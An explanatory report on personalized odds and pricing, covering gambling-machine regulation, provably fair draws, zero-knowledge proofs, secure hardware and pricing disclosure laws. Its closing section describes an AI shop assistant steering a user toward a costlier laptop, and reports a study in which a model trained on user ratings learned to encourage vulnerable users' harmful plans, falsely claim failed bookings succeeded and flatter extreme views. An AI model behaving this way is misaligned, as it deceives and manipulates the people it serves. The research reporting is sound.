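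Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, comes close to requiring equal treatment directly. Its *Gaming Device Control Programs* prohibits the amount of a bet, the style of play and the player's history from influencing the random numbers.

Other rules are less strict. Regulators around the world use standards from Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private testing company. A July 2026 draft of its online gambling standard would stop a game from adjusting the chance of a bonus based on previous awards "unless otherwise disclosed to the player" (GLI, 2026). Version 3.0, from 2020, has a similar exception for anything that the game's rules provide for. GLI also requires a theoretical payout of at least 75 percent. A points system like KOG's might therefore pass if the company explained it, but not if it told players that every draw had the same odds.

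### Compensated machines

Fruit machines, the slot machines in British pubs and arcades, may lawfully be compensated if a notice informs players. A compensated machine adjusts the chance of a win according to what it has already taken and paid out. For example, if a machine is set to pay back 80 percent of its takings and has paid out £700 after taking £1,000, it is £100 behind its target, so it raises the chance of a win until it catches up. After a run of large prizes, it lowers the chance.

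Such a machine adjusts its odds according to its own balance and has no information about who is playing. A player's odds fall after their own wins and after the wins of earlier players. A newcomer who starts playing just after a jackpot therefore gets poor odds through no choice of their own.

This rewards people who watch the machine and play only when its payouts are behind target. If one of them puts in £100 of the next £1,000 and gets back £130, the machine can still hit its 80 percent target by paying the other players £670 for their £900, a return of 74 percent.

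An online version could keep a separate balance for each account and lower a player's odds after a win. The British ban on compensated online games prohibits this kind of adaptation to an individual.

### Universal's near misses

A machine can also mislead players while giving everyone the same odds. In 1988 and 1989, Nevada's gambling regulators held hearings on slot machines made by Universal, a Japanese company. The machines first decided whether the player had won. *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) reports that if the player had lost, the machines chose a losing combination to display from a table, and often put jackpot symbols on the payline, the row that counts. Players kept seeing results that looked close to a jackpot.

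The Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says* reports that the regulators voted 4 to 1 to make Universal alter the machines, which made up nearly 10 percent of the state's 122,000 slot machines. Ed Allen, who ran the regulators' electronics laboratory, argued against the machines on the grounds that a sophisticated player should be able to estimate the odds by counting how often the winning symbols reach the payline.

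Suppose a jackpot needs a 7 on each of three reels, and each reel shows a 7 about once in 20 spins. If the reels are independent, the chance of a jackpot is 1 in 8,000 (20³). But if the machine adds 7s to losing results, so that each reel shows one every five spins, a player would calculate a chance of 1 in 125. Universal's display thus made this test unreliable, and players had no other test they could carry out from outside.

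Universal replied, with some justification, that nearly all slot machines mislead players to some degree. Its competitors used a computer to pick a position on a "virtual" reel with more stops than the physical one. In Harrigan's example, a high-paying symbol fills 2 of the 22 stops on the physical reel (9.1 percent), but the computer picks it only 2 times in 64 (3.1 percent).

Manufacturers could also surround a jackpot symbol with blanks that came up often. On one 72-stop reel, the jackpot symbol lands on the payline an average of once in 72 spins, just above it five times and just below it five times. This remained legal because the machine still picked each stop at random and displayed that stop.

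After the ruling, Nevada banned any "variable secondary decision which affects the result shown to the player". That phrase no longer appears in the minimum standards of Nevada's main regulation on gambling machines. Britain still forbids games from replacing one losing result with another that looks closer to a win, as does version 3.0 of the GLI standard.

### How a laboratory checks a game

British operators need approval from an independent test house before they release a new online game. From the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) and the laboratories' own standards, the process goes roughly like this:

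1. Run statistical tests on the random number generator.
2. Read the source code, the version of the program that people can read, and check its mathematics against the published rules.
3. Compile the source code into a working program, and confirm that it is identical to the one the company submitted. Otherwise the company could show the laboratory honest code and install something else.
4. Play the game automatically for a very large number of rounds, force rare events such as jackpots to occur, and play some rounds by hand.

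Step 2 is the most useful for finding adaptive odds. A rule that lowers the odds after the hundredth draw, or for players who spend a lot, must appear in the code or in data that the code reads, so the laboratory can find it without collecting results from real players.

A game may have many settings, and GLI accepts that a laboratory might not be able to test them all before the operator chooses among them. In Britain, the operator must send a game back for testing when a change affects its fairness, but the operator and its test house decide which changes do. The operator also checks its own compliance with the rule against changing odds during play, though a test house audits the operator's procedures once a year.

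Regulators compare digital fingerprints, called hashes, to make sure that a casino is still running the approved program. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a slot machine to check its software this way whenever it powers up, resets or has its door opened. A server that runs games for many machines must run the check at least every 24 hours, keep 90 days of results and refuse to run any program that fails.

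An inspector can also ask for the program's fingerprint at any time. Nevada requires machines to support SHA-1, an old hash function, for this. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, so a dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare a fair and an unfair program whose fingerprints match. Nevada also requires a version that mixes a key into the calculation. If the inspector picks a new key each time, the fingerprints of two programs prepared in advance should no longer match.

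The last check is to compare what each game actually pays with what it should pay. The Gambling Commission expects operators to do this, for example every day using the previous 30 days of play. Nevada requires machines that involve skill to calculate their payout every 10,000 games, and to stop if three results in a row are more than 4 percentage points from the expected payout.

Average payouts can hide targeting, just as average odds can. The Commission warns against combining so much data that errors disappear, but its example is a fault in the mobile version of a game, not a difference between kinds of player. It also tells operators to investigate complaints about fairness properly rather than just reply that the game passed its tests, because errors can get past testing.

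### The same odds, but a different menu

The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) forbids a casino's gaming machine to change how it works according to what it has actually paid out. But the machine may choose which games to present to a player based on an "identifier", a verifiable fact about that player. Identifiers include how often or how much someone spends, membership of a loyalty scheme, and skill.

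Suppose a casino has two approved games, one that pays back 95 percent and one that pays back 85 percent. At 600 one-dollar spins an hour, a player loses an average of $30 an hour on the first and $90 on the second. If the casino shows the first game to newcomers and only the second to loyal customers, both groups get certified odds, but the loyal customers lose three times as much. Certifying each game wouldn't rule this out, though the regulation isn't evidence that any casino does it.

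Each time the system assigns an identifier, Nevada requires it to log the time, the type of identifier, the reason and, if known, the player. The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires casinos to keep these logs for at least 30 days in an exportable form. An investigator who asked before the logs were deleted could see who had been sorted into which group, which could not be learned by playing the machines.

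Players have recently lost one form of notice. Nevada's Regulation 14 used to bar the odds from changing once a game had begun, and required the machine to display a prominent notice if they changed between games. The Nevada Gaming Control Board (2025) struck out both provisions in a December 2025 draft, and neither is in the August 2026 text. Under the new technical standards, the rules of play must instead explain what can change during a session and under what conditions. Players can still find this out by reading the rules, but otherwise they may not notice a change.

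### Draws that players can check

All of these checks require players to trust the laboratory and the regulator. Some online casinos use a method called "provably fair", which lets players check each draw on their own computers. The draft GLI standard has a section on generators of this kind.

The method relies on a commitment, a fingerprint that the operator publishes in advance to fix a value without revealing it. In this small example, a result from 0 to 9 wins a prize, and any other result up to 999 loses:

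1. The operator picks a secret number, say 417, attaches a long random string to it and publishes the fingerprint of the two together.
2. The player picks a number, say 586, and sends it to the operator.
3. The operator adds the two numbers and keeps the last three digits. The sum is 1,003, so the result is 3 and the player wins.
4. The operator reveals 417 and the random string.
5. The player computes their fingerprint, confirms that it matches the one from step 1 and repeats the addition.

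The random string keeps the operator's number secret. Without it, the player could compute the fingerprints of all 1,000 possible numbers, discover that the operator had picked 417 and answer with 583 to get a result of 0. The player's number stops the operator from choosing a losing result. If the player picks at random, every result is equally likely no matter what the operator picked.

Real systems replace the two numbers with long strings called seeds. They hash both seeds together with a counter, so the same pair can be used for many draws.

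The operator has to commit to its seed before it learns the player's. If the casino's web page picks the player's seed, the operator may know it first. It could then try seeds in private until it found one that gave the player no prize in the next 100 draws. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of winning, 37 percent of seeds would do that, so the operator would need about three tries. Players can prevent this by choosing a new seed after seeing the commitment.

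Done properly, this check proves that the operator fixed its part of the draw before it knew the player's part, and didn't change it afterwards. It doesn't prove that everyone had the same odds. Suppose the site tells Maya that results from 0 to 9 win, and tells Leo that only 0 to 4 do. If both get a 7, Maya wins and Leo loses, and both draws pass the check.

To close this gap, the operator could publish the prize table in one public place and include its fingerprint in every draw. Maya and Leo could then confirm that they had played under the same table. The table has to be public because an operator that sent each player a private copy could send them different tables. The table could also include a floor rule, which players could check because they know how many draws they have bought.

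Even then, the operator could charge Leo more per draw or give free draws only to Maya. It could also refuse to reveal its seed after a draw it lost, so the rules should treat a missing seed as a win for the player.

### Proving that one secret rule served everybody

A loot box needs nothing more complicated, since a company can simply publish its table of weights. A ride-hailing company would object to publishing its pricing model. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done as claimed without revealing its secret inputs:

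1. The company publishes one commitment to its model for all riders.
2. It publishes the list of inputs that the model may use, such as the route, the time and the number of free drivers nearby.
3. With each fare, it sends the rider's app a proof that the committed model produces this fare from these inputs.
4. The app checks the proof against the public commitment.

In symbols, the public knows the commitment *C*, the inputs *x* and the fare *y*. The company proves that it knows a model *w* and a random string *r* such that

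*C* = commit(*w*, *r*) and *y* = *f*(*w*, *x*)

If Maya's and Leo's proofs both verify against the same *C*, the same model priced both rides. The model can't have used Leo's purchase history directly, because *x* has no field for it.

It may seem impossible to check a long calculation without repeating it, but random tests make this feasible. Neural networks spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that *A* × *B* = *D*, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. The ordinary way of multiplying them takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *v*, and test whether

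*A*(*Bv*) = *Dv*

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If even one entry of *D* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the checker picks *v* from a large enough range after the company has fixed its answer. Zero-knowledge systems apply related tests to committed numbers, so the checker never sees the matrices.

Producing a proof takes the company much more computation than checking it takes the checker. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang generated a proof for a full run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025), by Qu and colleagues, took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much older model with roughly a hundredth as many parameters. The company Polyhedra reported in 2025 that its zkPyTorch software needed about 150 seconds for each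 token, or piece of a word, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

These systems ran on different hardware, so their times aren't directly comparable, but all are far slower than running the model alone. At 15 minutes per proof, one processor could prove 96 answers a day, so a service that gave a million answers a day would need more than 10,000 processors just for the proofs.

Pricing can be much easier. The formula that ZipRecruiter tested had 133 yes-or-no variables and fewer than 300 adjustable numbers, while the model in *zkLLM* had tens of millions of times as many adjustable numbers. The cost of proofs is therefore a weak excuse for not providing them for odds and simple pricing formulas, though it is a serious obstacle for large AI models.

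A company could reduce the work by proving only a sample of its answers. It would commit to each answer when giving it, and an auditor would later pick some at random for the company to prove. If 1 percent of the answers broke the rule, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The company must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick.

Auditors can also use proofs to check how a model behaves as a whole. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues describe a method in which a company commits to both its training data and its model, and proves that it trained the model on that data. An auditor can then request the result of a particular test on the secret model, along with a proof that the company ran the test correctly. They demonstrated the method on image classifiers and simple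 recommender systems. An auditor could use it to measure how often a recommendation changes when only the user's age changes.

### Secure hardware

Special processors are a cheaper way to show which program is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip runs the program in a part of memory that the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter, and uses the key to sign a statement containing the program's fingerprint. A user's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list.

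Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers that can show they are running software listed in a public log.

The computation runs at nearly normal speed because the chip signs a statement about the program instead of proving each step. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical language-model requests, which is small enough that a company could use this method for every answer it gives.

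The weakness is that users have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between processor and memory and extracted secret keys from systems with Intel and AMD chips. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about which program is running.

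The attack requires physical access to the server, which is hard for an outside hacker to get, but an operator that wants to deceive its users already has the servers in its own building. Secure hardware is therefore better evidence when another company runs the machines or when inspectors can visit them. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this problem because it relies on mathematics, not on who owns the computer.

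### What a valid proof leaves open

An operator can use the same program for everyone and still give players different odds. KOG could have proved that one program handled every draw in *GrandChase*, even though that program gave worse odds to players who had won before. To prove equal odds, an operator has to show that the program doesn't use the player's traits or history, or that changing them never changes the result.

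The permitted inputs can also carry hidden information. If the fare depends on the number of free drivers, and the company supplies that number, it could enter 12 for Maya and 9 for Leo at the same moment and place. The proof would correctly show that the model had calculated Leo's higher fare from 9 drivers. Inputs with many decimal places make this even easier. For example, the last two digits of a "demand index" of 1.3072 could encode how likely the rider is to accept a high price.

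One remedy is to prevent the company from choosing such inputs separately for each rider. The company could publish one rounded demand figure per district every minute, and every proof would have to use it. An outside source could sign the figures for facts such as traffic. Inputs that legitimately differ between riders are harder to handle. A pickup address is necessary for pricing a ride, but it also reveals something about the rider's income.

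A rule that learns, such as a contextual bandit, becomes a new model each time it updates its predictions, and each new model needs a new commitment. If the company updates the model once a day, riders who ask on the same day can still confirm that they faced the same one. If it updates after every request, each rider has a different commitment, so comparing commitments can't show whether the company treated riders alike.

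The company could prove that each update followed a fixed learning procedure, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did for training, but this would take a lot of computation for a large model. It could also keep the model unchanged for a day or a week at a time. The online retailer with more than 20 million customers chose its discounts once a day, so daily commitments would have suited it. If a bandit picks treatments at random, the company could prove which probabilities its model assigned for each customer, then choose with a "provably fair" draw.

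## What do disclosure laws, bans and compelled records bring to light?

Few companies are likely to prove how they treat each user unless a law makes them, and so far lawmakers have not required such proof. Some lawmakers require a notice beside the price and others ban personalized prices, while some regulators order companies to hand over their records.

### New York's notice

New York State enacted its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in May 2025. A business that sets a price with an algorithm using the buyer's personal data must display this sentence, in capitals, at or near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. Insurers and many financial firms are exempt. Ride-hailing apps can also use location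 data without displaying the notice if they use it only to calculate a fare from distance and time.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by compelling retailers to speak. The state held off enforcement during the case. A federal court in Manhattan dismissed the suit on 8 October 2025, according to Orrick (2025), a law firm. Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* (2025) reports that the court treated the required sentence as a plain statement of fact. The law took effect the next month, and the retailers appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports them, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025).

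Shoppers learn little from the notice. Suppose Maya sees a price of $10 and Leo sees $7 for the same item, and the seller used their data to set both prices. Both see the same notice, so neither finds out that Maya is paying more.

The state attorney general's office argues in the appeal that the notice helps consumers investigate whether they are paying a fair price and avoid spending more than others, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*. The office adds that retailers are free to explain how they use the data. The notice could prompt Maya to try another shop, but it doesn't give her another price to compare with hers.

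A cautious company may also put the notice on every price, since the statute does not penalize this. The notice would then appear even where personal data had changed the price by only a cent, and shoppers would probably stop reading it.

### What happens when the notice is missing

A shopper who sees no notice can't tell whether the price is the same for everyone or the company has broken the law. The attorney general has asked consumers to report undisclosed algorithmic pricing, but they would first have to discover it.

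The first public dispute started with a price test that outsiders had already exposed. On 8 January 2026, Attorney General Letitia James wrote to Instacart about grocery prices that had differed between shoppers. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* reports that the company had notices, but James thought they might not be clear enough and might have been missing from some product pages. She also asked Instacart for its pricing agreements with retailers and brands, and to explain how it chose the customers in its experiments. Instacart replied that it believed it was complying fully (Godoy, 2026, *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests*).

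Even if Instacart picked its test prices at random, as it says, it is unclear whether the law exempts such a test. To keep showing a shopper the same test price, a company normally has to link it to an account or device, and the statute counts such identifiers as personal data. Proskauer warns that pricing experiments may need a notice if they rely on identifiable data. If the courts agree, the same notice will appear on both targeted and randomly chosen prices.

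The penalty can reach $1,000 per violation, and the state doesn't have to prove that anybody lost money. But the statute doesn't define a violation. If 10,000 New Yorkers each saw 20 unlabelled prices in one day, the maximum penalty would be $1,000 if the court counted one violation per day, $10 million if it counted one per consumer, and $200 million if it counted one per displayed price.

Before suing, the attorney general must send a letter describing the problem and giving the company time to fix it. A company that fixes it in time may pay nothing, so it risks little by leaving out the notice until somebody complains. No penalty or lawsuit under the law appears to have become public.

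### The FTC's proposal

Under the proposed policy statement that the FTC published on 19 August 2026, sellers should clearly disclose that a price is personalized, on what basis, and from which types of data. This would apply where people reasonably expect everyone to get the same price. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably be misleading because it leaves out too much.

In the FTC's example of a notice that would probably be good enough, the seller states that the price depends on the buyer's estimated willingness to pay, and that the estimate comes from earlier purchases at the same shop through the same account. Maya could then shop without logging in, and could notice if the estimate is wrong because of, for example, an expensive gift she once bought for somebody else.

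Similarly, a US company that charges someone more because of a credit report already has to tell them so, and they can get a free copy of the report to check for errors. The FTC's hypothetical cases are harder for a buyer to detect. A hotel raises the price for a guest whose data suggest a trip to a funeral, or a grocery chain charges a household more for milk because data on the household show that several children live there.

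The proposed statement has less legal force than New York's statute. Congress hasn't given the FTC power to ban personalized pricing in general, and the statement would bind neither the agency nor companies. In each case, the FTC would still have to prove that a company broke an existing law, usually the one against unfair or deceptive practices. The statement also takes no position on whether a personalized price can be unfair when the seller has fully disclosed it.

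The statement is still a proposal. NetChoice, a technology trade group, asked the FTC to withdraw it for lack of evidence of a widespread problem, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). The FTC admits that the extent of personalized pricing is not well known. NetChoice is therefore right that evidence is lacking, but this is a weak reason to reject disclosure, which would help supply that evidence.

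Consumer groups object that the proposal is too mild. Truth in Advertising argues in *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) that disclosure is only a first step. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the Center for American Progress calls for limits on how businesses use personal data and for real consumer control over its use in pricing.

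### The European rule

Since May 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has required an online seller to tell buyers, before they commit to a purchase, if it used automated decision-making to personalize the price. This requirement doesn't cover dynamic pricing that responds only to the market.

| Rule | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|
| EU directive | An automated system personalized the price |
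| New York's law | An algorithm used the buyer's data to set the price |
| FTC proposal | The price is personal, on what basis, and from which types of data |

None of the three requires the seller to state what other buyers pay.

The European Commission has been preparing a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation in 2025 that covered unfair personalization, addictive design and loot boxes, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree on a text, so any new duties are probably years away.

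### Do companies comply? The evidence from loot boxes

Required notices about personalized prices are too new for good studies of compliance. Loot boxes offer better evidence because several countries have had rules on publishing odds for years, and anyone can open a game and check whether the odds are there.

China was the first country to require companies by law to publish loot box odds. Leon Xiao, a legal researcher, and colleagues checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there in 2020. Of the games with loot boxes, 95.6 percent published odds somewhere, but only 5.5 percent showed them automatically on the purchase screen, the most prominent form of disclosure. In the other games that published odds, players had to open another menu or find the company's website. The law let companies choose where to publish, and most chose a place that buyers could easily miss.

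Britain relied on the industry to regulate itself. Xiao and colleagues repeated the check on the highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain in 2021, and found odds in only 64 percent of those with loot boxes. One game out of 75 used the most prominent form of disclosure. The two countries differ in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that a legal duty gets more companies to publish odds than self-regulation does. It also suggests that a law has to specify where the odds must appear.

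South Korea's disclosure law took effect in March 2024, and the regulator GRAC actively monitors compliance. Xiao and Park (2025) found that mobile games there complied better than games do under industry self-regulation. In its July 2026 briefing, GRAC still described violations, including companies that published odds only for whole tiers of items. It was also stepping up enforcement against overseas companies, which are harder for it to reach.

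### Published odds and true odds

In these studies, researchers check whether a game displays a number, so a game can pass with a false one. Krafton's unwinnable items, for example, would have counted as compliant.

Checking the disclosed odds themselves takes far more work. Catching a secretly halved 1 percent chance takes about 2,000 draws, so testing one such prize in each of 100 games would take 200,000 draws, or roughly $300,000 at the price of a Nexon Cube. A regulator that can demand the server's weight table avoids this cost.

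Publishing odds still helps, even when some of them are false. A company has to look up its real odds to publish them, as Gravity and Wemade probably did around the Korean deadline. Publishing also commits the company to a number that an investigator can compare with its records. The sentence New York requires contains no number, so an investigator can check only whether the company should have displayed it.

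A price notice could work more like published odds if the seller also had to state its ordinary price. Maya would then see "$10, ordinary price $8". A seller could lie about the ordinary price, but two shoppers who compared screens could catch the lie if they had been shown different ordinary prices.

### Where personal prices are illegal

Several US states and cities have gone further and banned surveillance pricing. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes most of these bans.

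| Place | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey | Ban enacted |
| Seattle | Ban signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Council passed a ban by 44 to 5 on 12 November and sent it to the mayor |
| New York State | Legislature passed a ban in June; the governor had not signed it |

The New York City bill applies online and in stores, and the city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks the ban (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). It exempts transparent, "bona fide" discounts and rewards, such as loyalty programmes and student discounts. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. The state bill also has exceptions, and advocates worry that Governor Kathy Hochul could weaken it even if she signs it.

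The New York State Senate has also published a bill that would turn the disclosure law into a ban. It would widen the definition of an algorithm to include computer-generated rules, so a company could not escape the ban by arguing that its rules for treating each customer came from a machine-learning model rather than a programmer.

Bans face more legal risk than notices. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a state law that barred landlords from following certain software recommendations on rents. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that the judge treated the recommended rents as commercial speech, even though software had produced them. The state must therefore show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. Devlin thinks the state's pending ban, the One Fair Price Act, is among the laws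 most exposed to this argument. But the judge called the decision a close call, and the case concerned coordination between landlords, so a court could easily reach a different result on prices fitted to individual shoppers.

### How would anyone prove a breach?

To enforce a ban, a city has to show that personal data caused a price difference. A company can respond that demand had changed, that it assigned prices at random, or that the lower price was a permitted discount. Investigators with only outside access often can't rule out these explanations, as the Instacart study showed.

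Another problem is that the city's fines apply to individual transactions. As with the hotel prices that differed between Mac and Windows browsers, statistics can be good evidence that a company broke the ban without identifying any transaction to fine.

A breach is easiest to prove when it depends on something a tester can change. Smalley recounts how a reporter in San Francisco changed only the location of a web browser and found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms when it was set to Phoenix or the Midwest. A city inspector could repeat this test many times in an afternoon, but it would prove a breach only if the law counted a browser's location as personal data. A price that depended on ten years of purchases would be much harder to test.

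Employees can also expose a practice. To support its bill, the New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company who alleged that the app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. This could be better evidence than the Belgian newspaper's comparison of two phones, because an employee may have seen the code or the data. But it is one person's allegation, and settling it would require the pricing logs.

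A ban can change what companies do even if nobody proves a breach. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, expects some businesses to change their pricing across the country to avoid having separate rules for New York. But the public might not learn what those businesses had been doing before. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, told Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that surveillance pricing isn't yet widespread among mainstream retailers. If Saunders is right, a ban would change few prices now, so it would be hard to tell whether companies were obeying it or quietly breaking it.

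### The argument over discounts

Retailers defend personalized prices mainly as a source of discounts. The National Retail Federation claimed in its lawsuit that algorithmic pricing saves customers money, according to Law360's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). Consumer groups reply that a discount means little when the seller also sets the list price.

The privacy group EPIC uses the example of a box of cereal that has always cost $5 to show how a discount can hide a price increase. If the shop raises the list price to $9 and gives each customer a personal discount, someone who pays $7 seems to save $2 but pays $2 more than before. In *(Maryland) H.B. 895*, its testimony on a bill to ban surveillance pricing by food retailers, EPIC asked legislators to remove or narrow an exception for discounts and loyalty benefits. It also cited a 2012 newspaper investigation that found people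 in poorer areas got worse deals from the websites of Staples and Home Depot, which is some evidence against the claim that personal prices mostly help people with less money.

EPIC overstates its case when it argues that it would be illogical for a profit-seeking company to save every customer money. In Dubé and Misra's example of six buyers, roughly personalized prices raise the seller's revenue from $12 to $17 without making anyone pay more. A ban with no exceptions would prevent this outcome along with the harmful ones. But a shopper with a personal coupon can't tell whether it came from this kind of pricing or a harmful kind.

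EPIC's suggestions would make the two easier to tell apart. A discount would count only if the price was verifiably lower than a real market price the shop had published. Shops could still give discounts to large, defined groups, such as students or people who had bought ten coffees, if the conditions were public and customers chose to claim them. They could also charge more for delivery to a distant address when it cost them more.

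A student discount would pass this test. Uber's "flash" promotions would probably fail, because riders don't know why they get a particular discount or no discount. New York City's exemption for "transparent" discounts might lead to the same results, but the city or a court would have to decide how much a company must explain.

### Orders to hand over records

Unlike notices and bans, records can show whether a particular person's data changed what that person got. The Korean loot-box cases depended on such records.

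A company may disclose little unless it is required to answer. Senators asked Delta about its fares in a letter, which did not oblige it to respond, and House members later complained that it had left the questions largely unanswered. On 28 October 2026 the FTC issued formal orders requiring answers from nine companies by around 12 December. FTC (2026) describes the recipients as major airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms, while Smalley also names the retailers Walmart and Target.

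The orders cover both the prices customers see and the pay workers get, so the FTC could compare the passenger's fare with the driver's pay for the same Uber trip.

But the public may see little of what the companies hand over. When the FTC's staff reported on its earlier orders in January 2025, its most striking examples were hypothetical. The quality of the answers will also depend on what the agency asked for. A company can truthfully write that it uses purchase history "to improve relevance" without revealing that regular customers pay more. To detect this, the FTC would need to see the logs of individual prices or rerun the pricing system with only the purchase history changed.

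Proskauer reports that in January 2026 California's attorney general announced an investigation of businesses that may be using surveillance pricing in violation of the state's privacy law. That law limits companies to uses of personal data that consumers would expect. A company could therefore break the law even if it disclosed that a price was personalized, and investigators would need to trace where the data came from as well as how it affected the price.

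### Data for researchers under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act lets independent researchers, as well as regulators, obtain internal data from very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and a request works roughly like this:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator and explain which data they need to study a systemic risk, such as harm to minors.
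2. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.
3. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative.
5. The researchers publish their results free of charge.

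Researchers can ask for histories of what individual users saw, the data behind personalized recommendations and the results of randomized tests. Auditing a feed would then be much easier, because researchers could study tests in which the platform had already shown different rankings to similar people, instead of building a comparison feed with artificial accounts. Unlike the FTC's staff, they would also aim to make their results public.

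The law covers platforms that distribute other people's content or goods, so a company that sells loot boxes in its own game normally falls outside it. Researchers who wanted a large marketplace's price data would have to link their study to a systemic risk. They might be able to do so because the law counts threats to consumer protection among those risks.

Platforms have also resisted a simpler duty in the same law to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Two months earlier, it had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on the same duty. Internal data is more sensitive, so researchers can expect longer disputes over it.

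Any of these requests can fail if the company never kept the right records. A shop may store the price Maya paid but not the version of the model that set it, the data the model used or the chance she had of getting a lower price. If the model has changed every day since then, nobody can rerun her purchase. Nevada's logging rule for casinos avoids part of this problem. New York's notice law requires no such logging, so a company can comply with it and still have nothing useful to hand over a year later.

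## How could AI assistants adapt against the people they serve?

An AI assistant can treat Maya worse than Leo without changing a price or the odds of a draw. Suppose Maya asks a shop's assistant for a laptop for schoolwork. A $400 model would do, but the shop earns more on a $900 one, and the assistant has guessed from earlier chats that she has money to spare. It could steer her in several ways:

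- It could call the cheaper laptop "basic" and the other one "dependable".
- It could list three laptops, none under $800.
- It could mention the $400 laptop but leave out that it runs everything her school requires.
- It could wait to suggest the $900 laptop until she complains that her old one crashed before a deadline.

Each laptop costs the same for everyone, and every sentence the assistant writes may be true. In the function *f*, the treatment is now the assistant's whole answer, and the history includes anything Maya has ever typed. People tell assistants about their health, debts and worries, and a memory feature can carry these details into later conversations.

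The same abilities make assistants useful. If Leo has mentioned a nut allergy, he will want the assistant to leave out restaurants that cook everything in peanut oil.

An AI assistant can adapt against its users without anyone writing a rule for it. Developers rate a language model's answers, or have others rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If anxious users rate flattering answers highly, the model can learn to flatter them. An inspector could have found KOG's hidden points in the game's code, but a learned tendency like this exists only in the model's billions of adjustable numbers.

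### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn such habits from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked with users simulated by other language models, who rated its answers. Before the next round, they trained it to give more answers like the well-rated ones. They set up four situations in which bad behavior would earn good ratings.

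| Situation | What the simulated user liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about, for example, a temptation to use drugs | Support for the harmful plan | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The short-term experience of trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
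| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths. So Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent.

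Even when only 2 percent of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and gave everyone else sound advice. It did this even when the background text did not describe anyone as gullible.

An invented example shows why training leads to this. Among 1,000 users, 20 give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90 percent of the time and to sound advice 40 percent of the time. The other 980 give a thumbs-up to encouragement 10 percent of the time and to sound advice 70 percent of the time. Giving everyone sound advice gets 694 thumbs-ups on average, and giving everyone encouragement gets 116. Encouraging only the 20 and giving the rest sound advice gets 704. The gain is small, but a system that maximizes approval will treat the two groups differently if it can tell them apart.

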